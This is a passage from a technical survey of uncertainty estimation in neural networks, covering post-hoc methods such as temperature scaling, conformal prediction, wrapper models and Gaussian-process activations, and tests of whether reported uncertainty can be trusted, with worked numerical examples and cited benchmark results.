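where D contains only the fine-tuning data. The formula treats the billions of weights in W₀ as known exactly. If B is fixed and A varies, an adapter of rank 8 can change a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in 32,768 independent directions, or 0.2% of the total. ScalaBL allows eight. The experiments on Laplace-LoRA and ScalaBL placed adapters only on the query and value matrices of each attention layer and on the output layer, so all the other matrices had no uncertainty at all.

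Suppose a model fine-tuned on school science receives a question about a rare disease that its pretraining text barely covered. Different pretraining runs might have produced different answers, but every sampled adapter shares the same pretrained weights W₀, so they may all repeat the same mistake. Fine-tuning on more school science questions would narrow the distribution over adapters further without adding information about the disease. Low disagreement among adapters therefore means that the fine-tuning data constrain the adapter tightly, not that the pretrained model can answer correctly.

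The ScalaBL experiments included a milder version of this situation. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, the model had a calibration error of 2.4% on OpenBookQA but 16.9% on college chemistry, where it answered about half the questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 23.3% on chemistry, so the Bayesian adapter removed less than a third of the error. The chemistry questions were still multiple-choice, and Samplawski and colleagues leave uncertainty in open-ended answers to future work.

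## Adding uncertainty without retraining the model

Users can still apply some extrinsic methods when the access checks rule out variational inference, evidential training and the Laplace approximation. What these methods can add depends on how much of the model the user can access.

| Method | What the user needs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Class probabilities and labelled held-out data | Better calibrated probabilities |
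| Split conformal prediction | Predictions and labelled held-out data | A set or interval with a stated average coverage |
| Wrapper model | Inputs, outputs and labelled data | An estimate of the likely error |
| Dirichlet meta-model | Features from inside the network and labelled training data | A distribution over class probabilities |
| Gaussian process activations | Readable weights and activations, and training inputs | A variance for each output |

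### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by the constant T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled data the model did not train on. This T is unrelated to the temperature of a cold posterior. A user who sees only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of these powers. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10.

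Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same, and it needs no extra network runs. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a strong baseline but warn that it improves calibration only on familiar inputs. Two inputs with the same raw scores still get the same probabilities after scaling, even if only one resembles the training data. With two classes, scaling can't change how inputs rank by confidence, so the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs stays the same.

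### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of labels, or an interval for regression, that contains the true value at a chosen rate. This rate is the coverage. The split version works with any model:

1. Set aside labelled examples that the model did not train on.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the model does badly. Common choices are one minus the probability of the true label, or the absolute error for regression.
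3. Sort the scores. For n scores and a 10% error allowance, multiply n + 1 by 0.9, round up, and take the score at that position as the threshold.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With 999 calibration scores, the threshold is the 900th smallest. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of all 1,000 examples is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, even if the model predicts badly.

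If the 900th score is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 give a set of two classes, while 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give a set of one. But if a model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the set is empty, so the size of a set does not always measure uncertainty.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new inputs. Across calibration sets of 999 scores, the true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. With 99 scores, the standard deviation is about 3 points.

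The guarantee also does not apply to individual inputs or groups. If 90% of patients belong to a common group with 95% coverage and the rest to a rare group with 45%, the overall coverage is still 90%. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) points out that guaranteeing exact coverage for every input requires strong assumptions.

The method also doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. If the score is the absolute error and the threshold is 4, every interval is the prediction plus or minus 4, even for inputs far from the training data. *CREDO* (2026) notes that even scores that adapt to the input often reflect mainly aleatoric uncertainty. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) describes its conformal scores for classification as a mixture of label randomness, model error and the effect of the calibration set's limited size.

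Cabezas and colleagues propose EPICSCORE, which uses part of the calibration set to fit a Bayesian model of the scores. It converts each score into its predicted percentile at that input, then finds the threshold from the percentiles in the rest of the calibration set. Suppose the score is the absolute error and the threshold is the 90th percentile. If the Bayesian model puts that percentile at an error of 2 near the data and 6 in a gap, the intervals are ±2 near the data and ±6 in the gap. In the paper's regression example, which has almost no training data between x = 7 and x = 8, standard intervals stayed narrow there, while EPICSCORE's widened.

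The average coverage holds even if this Bayesian model is wrong, but how much the intervals widen in a gap depends entirely on the model, which may be a Gaussian process, a set of regression trees or a network with Monte Carlo dropout. EPICSCORE therefore spares the user from choosing a prior over the original weights but still requires one for the scores.

### Wrappers around a model's inputs and outputs

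A wrapper is a second model that learns to predict when the first one is wrong, without access to the first one's weights or features. The UQ360 toolkit from Ghosh and colleagues includes one that adds prediction intervals to an existing regressor, such as a set of boosted trees, in a few lines of code.

Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, train a second network, g, which receives both the input and the original prediction f(x). It outputs a variance and minimises

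(y − f(x))²/(2g) + ½ ln g

with f(x) held fixed. If similar inputs have errors of 2 and 4, the best value of g is their mean square, (4 + 16)/2 = 10. The variance therefore combines noise in the outcome with the original model's mistakes. It can be too small if the original model fits the wrapper's training data better than it fits new data.

Bramlage and Curio tested their wrapper on a network that estimates depth from photographs of rooms, using about 3,000 of its training images. On ordinary test images, the wrapper had a negative log-likelihood of −2.33 (lower is better), compared with −1.72 for an ensemble of five, and its uncertainty ranked the errors better. But it detected mirrored photographs with an AUROC of only 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the ensemble. Training the wrapper on altered images greatly improved detection, so detection depends on which unfamiliar inputs the developer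 anticipates. Because the wrapper used the same architecture as the original network, it roughly doubled the computation for each prediction.

Mena and colleagues take the probabilities returned by a classifier behind a web interface, multiply them by a number β, and use the products as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's mean equals the original output. If the classifier returns probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, the standard deviation of the third is 0.20 with β = 5 and 0.11 with β = 20. A small network trained on labelled examples from the user's task predicts β from the input.

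The wrapper was tested on sentiment classifiers trained on one kind of review and applied to another. Refusing the 10% most uncertain cases raised accuracy by 3.4 to 5.9 percentage points in the four tests. In the hardest test, which applied a classifier trained on Yelp reviews to film reviews, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 82.4%, and to 93.6% when the system refused 30% of cases. The wrapper's uncertainty was also a better guide to which cases to refuse than the entropy of the original probabilities.

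The meaning of β is less clear. Both the training loss and the uncertainty score use the average of several draws from the Dirichlet distribution. With unlimited draws, that average would equal the original prediction whatever the value of β, so the score would equal the entropy of the original output. The wrapper's advantage must therefore depend on random variation in a limited number of draws, so its score is a practical way to rank cases but does not measure the amount of uncertainty.

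A user who has the training data but can't change the model can estimate epistemic uncertainty more directly. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) keeps the original predictor for decisions and trains auxiliary classifiers from different starting points or on resampled data. The uncertainty score is the average divergence between the original model's prediction and those of the auxiliary classifiers. This takes as much training as an ensemble, and the auxiliary classifiers must be about as good as the original model, or the divergence will partly reflect their errors.

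### A Dirichlet meta-model on frozen features

A second model can use information in a network's internal features that the final output discards. For example, an unfamiliar image may resemble familiar ones in the last layer but differ from them in an earlier one. In their 2022 paper on Dirichlet meta-models, Shen and colleagues attach small trainable layers to several points inside a frozen classifier. Each added layer produces a short list of numbers, and a final layer combines the lists into Dirichlet parameters.

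The meta-model trains on the original training set with the expected cross-entropy plus a KL penalty. This is the loss with a fixed target, so the width of the meta-model's Dirichlet distribution does not measure how much data the model was trained on. With the penalty weight of 0.001 used for CIFAR-10, one label counts as 1,000 observations.

The developers also changed when training stops. They held back a fifth of the training images, made altered copies of them by shuffling pixels, blurring and changing contrast, and stopped training when the meta-model best separated the copies from the originals.

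The table gives the AUROC for a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. The original network and the versions without a Dirichlet distribution use entropy as the score, and the Dirichlet versions use mutual information. LULA is an earlier method that adds hidden units to a trained network and needs unfamiliar images for training.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | Classrooms | Tiny-ImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
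|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.864 | 0.908 | 0.890 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
| Last layer retrained, new stopping rule | 0.930 | 0.902 | 0.919 | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| LULA | 0.971 | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.900 | 0.977 |
| Meta-model, final features only | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.912 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| Meta-model, ordinary cross-entropy | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.947 |
| Full Dirichlet meta-model | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.952 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

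The large improvement required both the earlier features and the Dirichlet output. The score on corrupted images is weak evidence, because the stopping rule used the same kinds of alteration as that test set. The scores in the other four columns are stronger evidence, although the second row shows that the stopping rule alone can help. On CIFAR-100, the gain over the original network ranged from 0.018 on classrooms to 0.250 on corrupted images.

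Training the meta-model took 66.5 seconds on one graphics processor, and using a tenth of the training data gave nearly the same detection scores. The meta-model was less useful for finding ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the highest class probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.858 for the meta-model and 0.868 for the original network. The meta-model also makes its own class predictions, so anyone who must keep the original network's predictions should take only the uncertainty score from the meta-model.

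### Gaussian process activations

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) places the uncertainty in the activation functions, such as ReLU, instead of in the weights. Its method, GAPA, replaces each function with a Gaussian process whose prior mean is the original function. The user runs the training inputs through the network once and stores the signals that reach the chosen layer. GAPA then conditions the Gaussian process on the original function's values at these stored points. Because these values equal the prior mean, conditioning leaves the mean unchanged and only reduces the variance nearby.

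With one stored point, a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²). It is 0 at the stored point, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. In practice, GAPA groups the stored signals into clusters and works from the 50 cluster centres nearest to each new signal. It then passes the variance through the remaining layers using the single-pass rules described for variational networks, ignoring correlations between units.

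GAPA leaves the raw scores unchanged because it treats the later layers as linear around the original signal. To compute class probabilities, however, it shrinks each raw score according to its variance, as in the probit formula, which can change the predicted class. For example, scores of 2.0 and 1.8 with variances of 5 and 0 become 1.16 and 1.8, so the prediction switches to the second class. Reading the class from the raw scores keeps the original predictions.

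The next table compares GAPA with other methods on a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10. VaLLA is a variational version of the linearised Laplace approximation.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | AUROC, house numbers | Set-up time | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.252 | 0.924 | None | 0.9 s |
| Last-layer Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 0.202 | 0.933 | 62 s | 2.2 s |
| VaLLA | 0.188 | 0.960 | 7.3 hours | 364 s |
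| GAPA | 0.230 | 0.953 | 10 s | 3.3 s |

GAPA came close to VaLLA's detection score in less than a hundredth of VaLLA's test time, but last-layer Laplace was faster still and had a better likelihood than GAPA. On MNIST, GAPA detected clothing with an AUROC of 0.976 using mutual information, compared with 0.962 for an ensemble, but its calibration error was 0.016, up from 0.005 for the original network. Detection was best with GAPA in the final hidden layer and likelihood was best with it one layer earlier, so users have to decide which matters more.

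The main limitation Bergna and colleagues name is memory. For a language model with signals of 3,072 numbers, storing 100,000 points takes about 1.2 gigabytes per layer at four bytes per number. The method needs no labels for classification, but regression requires labelled data to train a separate noise estimate.

The variance is also harder to interpret than the term "Gaussian process" suggests. It measures a new signal's distance from the stored signals, on a scale set by their typical spread and by the median distance between training inputs. It doesn't represent uncertainty about a ReLU's output, which is known exactly for any signal, and it doesn't depend on the labels or on how well they determine the prediction.

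GAPA's uncertainty scores depend heavily on the stored data. In an experiment with LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, Bergna and colleagues stored signals from Wikipedia text and tested whether GAPA could recognise text from other websites as unfamiliar. With at least about 1,000 stored points, it did better than any single temperature, even one chosen using the test labels. But they note that LLaMA had probably seen such web text in training. The score therefore measured distance from the chosen reference text rather than from what the model had learned.

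### What replaces the prior

These methods need no prior over the original weights, but each relies on another assumption about unlabeled inputs. Conformal prediction assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration set. GAPA and the meta-model assume that unfamiliar inputs produce unfamiliar features. A wrapper assumes that a second model can predict errors where it has seen none.

The linear model with two weights was trained only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Conformal prediction with calibration data at the same inputs gives a 90% interval of about ±1.7 at every input. At (1, −1), the exact posterior gives a 90% interval of ±2.85. If the prior is right, the Bayesian interval covers 90% of outcomes at that input, while the conformal interval covers about two thirds.

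If the weights come from a distribution with variance 10 instead of the prior's 1, the Bayesian interval covers 47% of outcomes at (1, −1) and the conformal interval covers about 30%. The Bayesian interval's extra width came entirely from the prior, so a user would need to collect labels near (1, −1) to find out whether either interval is wide enough.

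## Testing whether the reported uncertainty can be trusted

A low uncertainty score alone does not show whether the data determine the answer or the method has failed. Six tests can help distinguish these cases. The third, fourth and sixth can be run on a finished model.

| Test | Failure it can expose | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Train on growing subsets | Epistemic uncertainty that does not fall as data accumulate | Yes |
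| Compare with known probabilities | Wrong probabilities or spreads of the wrong width | Yes, on synthetic data |
| Compare with cheap scores | A method that adds nothing | No |
| Move inputs away from the training data | High confidence where there were no examples | No |
| Vary label noise and data separately | Two scores that measure the same thing | Yes |
| Manipulate inputs on purpose | Warnings that an attacker can avoid | No |

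### Train on growing subsets

The first test is to train the same model on, for example, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the data and plot the average mutual information on a fixed test set. The curve should fall as the amount of data grows, but it stayed nearly flat for standard evidential classifiers, and other methods can also fail this test.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on parts of CIFAR-10 and measured the networks' disagreement by mutual information. With 1,000 images or more, mutual information fell as the training set grew, but below 1,000 it rose with more data. Misclassified images had clearly higher mutual information than correctly classified ones when the training set was large. When it was small, the two groups had similar values, so mutual information was of little use for detecting errors.

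Fellaji and Pennerath also varied the width of networks with two hidden layers, using ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. A wider network can fit the same data in more ways, so its epistemic uncertainty should be higher, but on the MNIST digits it was lower. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty collapsed in wide networks trained on few images, where they expected it to peak. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the wider networks were somewhat more accurate. In these networks, mutual information tended to be lower for photographs of house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, as if the house numbers were more familiar, and the AUROC was below 0.5. The same reversal appeared in narrow networks trained on many images, and they had no explanation for it.

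Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found a more regular pattern. For dropout, ensembles and networks with a few sampled layers, average epistemic uncertainty mostly followed a power law, N^γ, where N is the number of training examples and γ is negative. The two studies may not conflict, because one of the main CIFAR-10 experiments by Rosso and colleagues used at least 12,500 images, a quarter of the training set. That is well above the size at which the ResNet ensembles gave irregular results.

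A power law lets a team estimate how much data it needs. If mutual information averages 0.08 with 10,000 examples and 0.04 with 40,000, the exponent γ is ln 0.5/ln 4 = −0.5, and reaching 0.01 would take 640,000 examples. On a small artificial dataset, these extrapolations agreed well with later measurements on up to a million points. But γ varied unpredictably with design choices, so there is no standard value to compare it with.

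Epistemic uncertainty did not always fall with more data. It rose when Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the loss. With a Laplace approximation over the adapter of Phi-2, a pretrained language model, it stayed flat across all subsets of the fine-tuning data, which they attribute to the enormous amount of pretraining data. Larger ResNets had higher uncertainty under IVON but not under dropout, and larger vision transformers with dropout had lower uncertainty.

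A falling curve is still weak evidence that the numbers are right. Dividing every score by ten would leave γ unchanged.

### Compare with known probabilities

Checking the numbers themselves requires data for which the right answer is known. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, scattered points from two classes around a centre, drawing the distance r from a different gamma distribution for each class. In one dataset both distributions had a shape of 3, with scales of 2 and 4. The odds that a point belongs to the more widely spread class are then

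e^(r/4)/8

The classes are equally likely at r = 8.3, and the wider class has a probability of 95% at r = 20.

The comparison covered four neural-network methods: an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout and the evidential method of Sensoy and colleagues. It also covered a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the density of the data. Training sets ranged from 250 to 10,000 points for each method. All six methods were fairly well calibrated on ordinary test points. As the training set grew, the average standard deviation of the class probability rose for the evidential network and fell or stayed constant for the other five methods.

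The differences appeared far from the data. At distances of 700 to 1,000, the neural networks gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 with almost no uncertainty, while the Gaussian process stayed near 0.5 with high uncertainty. The extreme probabilities were right for the dataset above, where the odds are already about nine billion to one at r = 100, but only by luck, because the networks had practically no training points at that distance.

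A third dataset removed the role of luck by giving both classes the same distribution, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the ensembles' and dropout network's predictions now varied greatly with the direction and the training settings. The evidential network could predict 0.5, but with an uncertainty close to zero. With no data, a uniform prior gives a standard deviation of 0.289, and the mixture model came close to that.

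Grefsrud and colleagues also searched over network sizes and training settings. Some settings gave higher uncertainty far from the data, but those networks classified ordinary test points worse. They advise scientists to build artificial data that resemble their own, because two-dimensional points represent few real problems. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) released a more realistic option, 13 partly synthetic versions of public datasets with known posteriors. Users can compare a model's aleatoric and epistemic estimates with the correct values.

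### Compare with cheap scores

*Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) compared uncertainty methods with two scores that take little computation, using seven two-class tabular datasets. The first score, the standard baseline, was the model's highest class probability. The second was the average distance to the ten nearest training examples with the same label, and does not depend on the model.

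The unfamiliar data came from one group kept out of training, such as women in a dataset on income, with the column that identified the group deleted. The table compares the scores that take little compute with those of two intrinsic methods, an ensemble of ten networks and CatBoost, a boosted-tree method that estimates its own uncertainty. Shift detection means deciding whether a whole batch of data differs from the ordinary test data.

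| Score | AUROC, finding errors | AUROC, unfamiliar cases | Accuracy, shift detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.798 | 0.506 | 0.899 |
| Ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.748 | 0.579 | 0.932 |
| CatBoost, epistemic uncertainty | 0.676 | 0.551 | 0.895 |
| Ensemble's highest class probability | 0.798 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Distance to training examples | Not reported | 0.639 | 0.956 |

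With two classes, the entropy of the averaged prediction always ranks cases in the same order as the highest class probability, so their scores had to be equal (both were 0.798). The epistemic scores are informative, and they were worse than the highest probability at finding errors and worse than distance at finding unfamiliar cases. They were also slightly worse for choosing which cases to hand to an expert.

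Distance did not do well in absolute terms either. Without the sex column, many women's records probably resemble men's, so some of the "unfamiliar" cases may have been familiar. The benchmark is too small to show that epistemic scores are useless on tabular data. But a vendor who reports an AUROC without these two baselines has not shown that the method adds anything.

### Move away from the training data

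ReLU networks tend to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data. Each unit is either off or linear, so the network splits the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, the raw scores change at a constant rate, and the softmax turns the growing gap between them into near certainty.

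Suppose in this last region the gap between two classes is 1 + 0.4t, where t is the distance travelled. The table shows the resulting confidence. The values in the last two columns are based on a Gaussian over the weights that gives the gap a standard deviation of 0.5t, and on the probit formula used with the Laplace approximation.

| Distance t | Gap between scores | Ordinary confidence | Standard deviation of the gap | Confidence with the Gaussian |
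|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 41 | 1.00 | 50 | 0.79 |
| No limit | No limit | 1 | No limit | 0.78 |

Hein and colleagues proved the result for single networks in 2019. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extended the argument to ensembles, dropout and other methods that average over several ReLU networks. They showed that as one feature grows without limit, the highest class probability, the variance, the entropy and the mutual information approach fixed values. They assume that, in the final linear region the input enters in each network, every raw class score depends on every feature.

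The fixed value depends on whether the networks predict the same class, not on how far away the input is. Mutual information is zero if all the networks assign 100% probability to the same class. With two classes, it reaches its maximum if half the networks assign 100% to one class and half to the other. A diverse ensemble can therefore still flag a distant input, but the theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed. In experiments on two interlocking crescents of points, dropout and an ordinary ensemble had large areas of constant uncertainty. This was less of a problem for an ensemble trained to keep its members different.

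Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, offer a partial remedy for overconfidence far from the training data. With a Gaussian over the weights, the score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance from the data, so their ratio levels off. They prove that, for two classes, confidence then approaches a limit below 1, and that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough. The limit depends on the Gaussian's covariance and may still be high.

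Kristiadi and colleagues tested last-layer Laplace on two CIFAR-10 classes, using random noise scaled up 100 times as inputs far from the training data. Average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, and the AUROC for separating noise from test images rose from 0.113 to 0.995. But confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. They had chosen the prior variance partly by rewarding low confidence on noise, which makes the test easier.

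The theorem covers only two-class problems, and results with more classes were mixed. On all ten MNIST digits, last-layer Laplace was still 99.9% confident on noise scaled up 2,000 times, and its AUROC was 0.096. A Kronecker-factored approximation over all layers reduced the confidence to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.973. In a less extreme test, with house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network, last-layer Laplace raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964.

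Corrupted photographs test a smaller and more common change. Even the most careful posterior sampling did no better than one ordinary network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reimplemented 19 methods and tested whether their uncertainty could still separate wrong answers from right ones at five strengths of corruption. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest strength, but the AUROC for this task hardly changed for nearly all methods. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy.

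The methods also ranked differently on the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.5 or less on nine of the 13 tasks. A good result on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to performance on another dataset, and the test needs to include the kinds of corruption that the model will encounter in use.

### Vary label noise and data separately

A user can tell whether more labels would help only if the aleatoric and epistemic scores measure different things. One way to check is to flip a known share of the training labels, which should raise the aleatoric score, and separately to remove training examples, which should raise the epistemic score. Each change should have little effect on the other score.

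A small link between estimated epistemic uncertainty and noise in the outcome can be legitimate, because a variance score rises with that noise. After 100 tosses, the variance of an estimated probability of heads is about 0.0025 for a fair coin and 0.0009 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Mutual information is about 0.005 in both cases, so it is the better choice for this test.

Mucsányi and colleagues split the entropy of trained networks' predictions into expected entropy and mutual information, and measured how strongly the two were correlated. They tested 12 methods, including ensembles, dropout, last-layer Laplace and evidential networks. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods on CIFAR-10. Some correlation is unavoidable on ImageNet because its ambiguous images are also rarer, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate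 that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

Two unrelated scores, with a correlation of only 0.15, did better. One was the uncertainty of an ordinary network. The other was the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The detector was the best at recognising corrupted images and had no correlation with disagreement among human annotators, the benchmark's measure of aleatoric uncertainty. However, the developers had tuned it on the same strength of corruption as the test, and its advantage vanished at the next strength.

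*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports the correlation between a model's epistemic score and the true aleatoric uncertainty, which should be close to zero. It was 0.312 for a network trained from scratch and 0.985 for a pretrained one. A team that fine-tunes a pretrained model therefore can't rely on a separation test run on a network trained from scratch.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) tries to reduce the correlation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty scores by learning them with separate sets of parameters. One set predicts the model's reducible errors and the other predicts how ambiguous the labels are. This substantially reduced the correlation on five benchmarks without harming predictions. The method needs data that record ambiguity, such as several annotations per example, which most training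 sets lack.

### Manipulate inputs on purpose

The tests so far do not cover deliberate attempts to fool the model. An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice a meaningful difference, but enough to change the model's answer. Some researchers hoped uncertainty estimates would flag such inputs, because they do not come from the natural distribution of the data.

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four kinds of network that output a Dirichlet distribution, including those of Sensoy and colleagues and of Charpentier and colleagues. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, high certainty was a good sign of a correct answer, with an area under the precision-recall curve between 92.9% and 98.7%. Under a moderate attack, the area fell to between 7.8% and 37.6%. The attack also reduced the share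 of correct answers, which itself lowers the area, so the drop overstates how much worse certainty became at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

More importantly, when the attacker targeted only the label, none of the four networks reliably detected manipulated inputs by giving them higher uncertainty. Some altered images got a wrong label with more certainty than the original image's label had. Kopetzki and colleagues also showed that an attacker who targets the uncertainty instead can make familiar inputs look unfamiliar, or the reverse. Two of the networks were better at detecting weaker attacks, so success against a weak attack is poor evidence of security.

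A more accurate posterior does not protect uncertainty estimates from adversarial attacks. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested networks trained with dropout, two kinds of variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and fairly simple attacks defeated all of them. The uncertainty estimates failed to flag manipulated inputs even when the attacks targeted only accuracy. When the networks were used to detect unfamiliar images, attacks made them reject mostly familiar ones.

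Several earlier papers reported that Bayesian neural networks resist adversarial attacks. Feng and colleagues found implementation errors in the published code and could no longer reproduce the robustness after fixing them. Testing a claim of robustness therefore requires a strong attack on the whole system, including the averaging over networks and the rule that rejects uncertain cases.

### From a score to a decision

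A method's success on one test is weak evidence that it will succeed on others. In the ImageNet benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the Mahalanobis detector was the best at recognising corrupted images but could not separate right from wrong answers on ordinary ones. Last-layer Laplace and temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but were no better than the ordinary network at assigning higher uncertainty to wrong answers. Evidential methods were the best at this but made more errors.

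Decisions that weigh costs also require accurate error probabilities. Suppose an error costs $1,000 and referring a case to a specialist who is always right costs $50. Referral then saves money on average whenever the probability of an error is above 5% ($50/$1,000). Out of 1,000 cases, 800 are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and 200 are hard, with an error rate of 20%. The table compares three models that make the same predictions but report different error probabilities.

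| Reported for easy and hard cases | Cases referred | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 20% (correct) | 200 | 16 | $26,000 |
| 1% and 4% | 0 | 56 | $56,000 |
| 10% and 40% | 1,000 | 0 | $50,000 |

All three models rank the cases identically and have the same AUROC for finding errors, 0.77. The second model refers nobody and costs more than twice as much as the first. The third refers everyone, so its uncertainty estimate doesn't help decide whom to refer.

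Detecting unfamiliar images doesn't help identify the hard familiar cases. If 50 unfamiliar cases are added, a detector that gives them all a high score and every familiar case the same low score has a perfect AUROC of 1 for unfamiliar cases and refers all 50. But it leaves the 200 hard familiar cases with the model, so the familiar cases still cost $56,000 instead of $26,000. Mutual information is also not a probability of error, so it can't be compared directly with the 5% cut-off.

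A user who has labelled cases from the same source can choose the cut-off by its measured cost instead of trusting the reported probabilities. Any cut-off between the easy and hard scores would bring the cost of all three models to $26,000. The number of labels near the cut-off matters most. If the true error rate there is 5%, the observed rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points with 400 cases. With 25 cases, the standard error is 4.4 points, which is too large to show whether referral saves money. Unfamiliar inputs often have no labels, and a cut-off chosen on familiar cases may be wrong for them.
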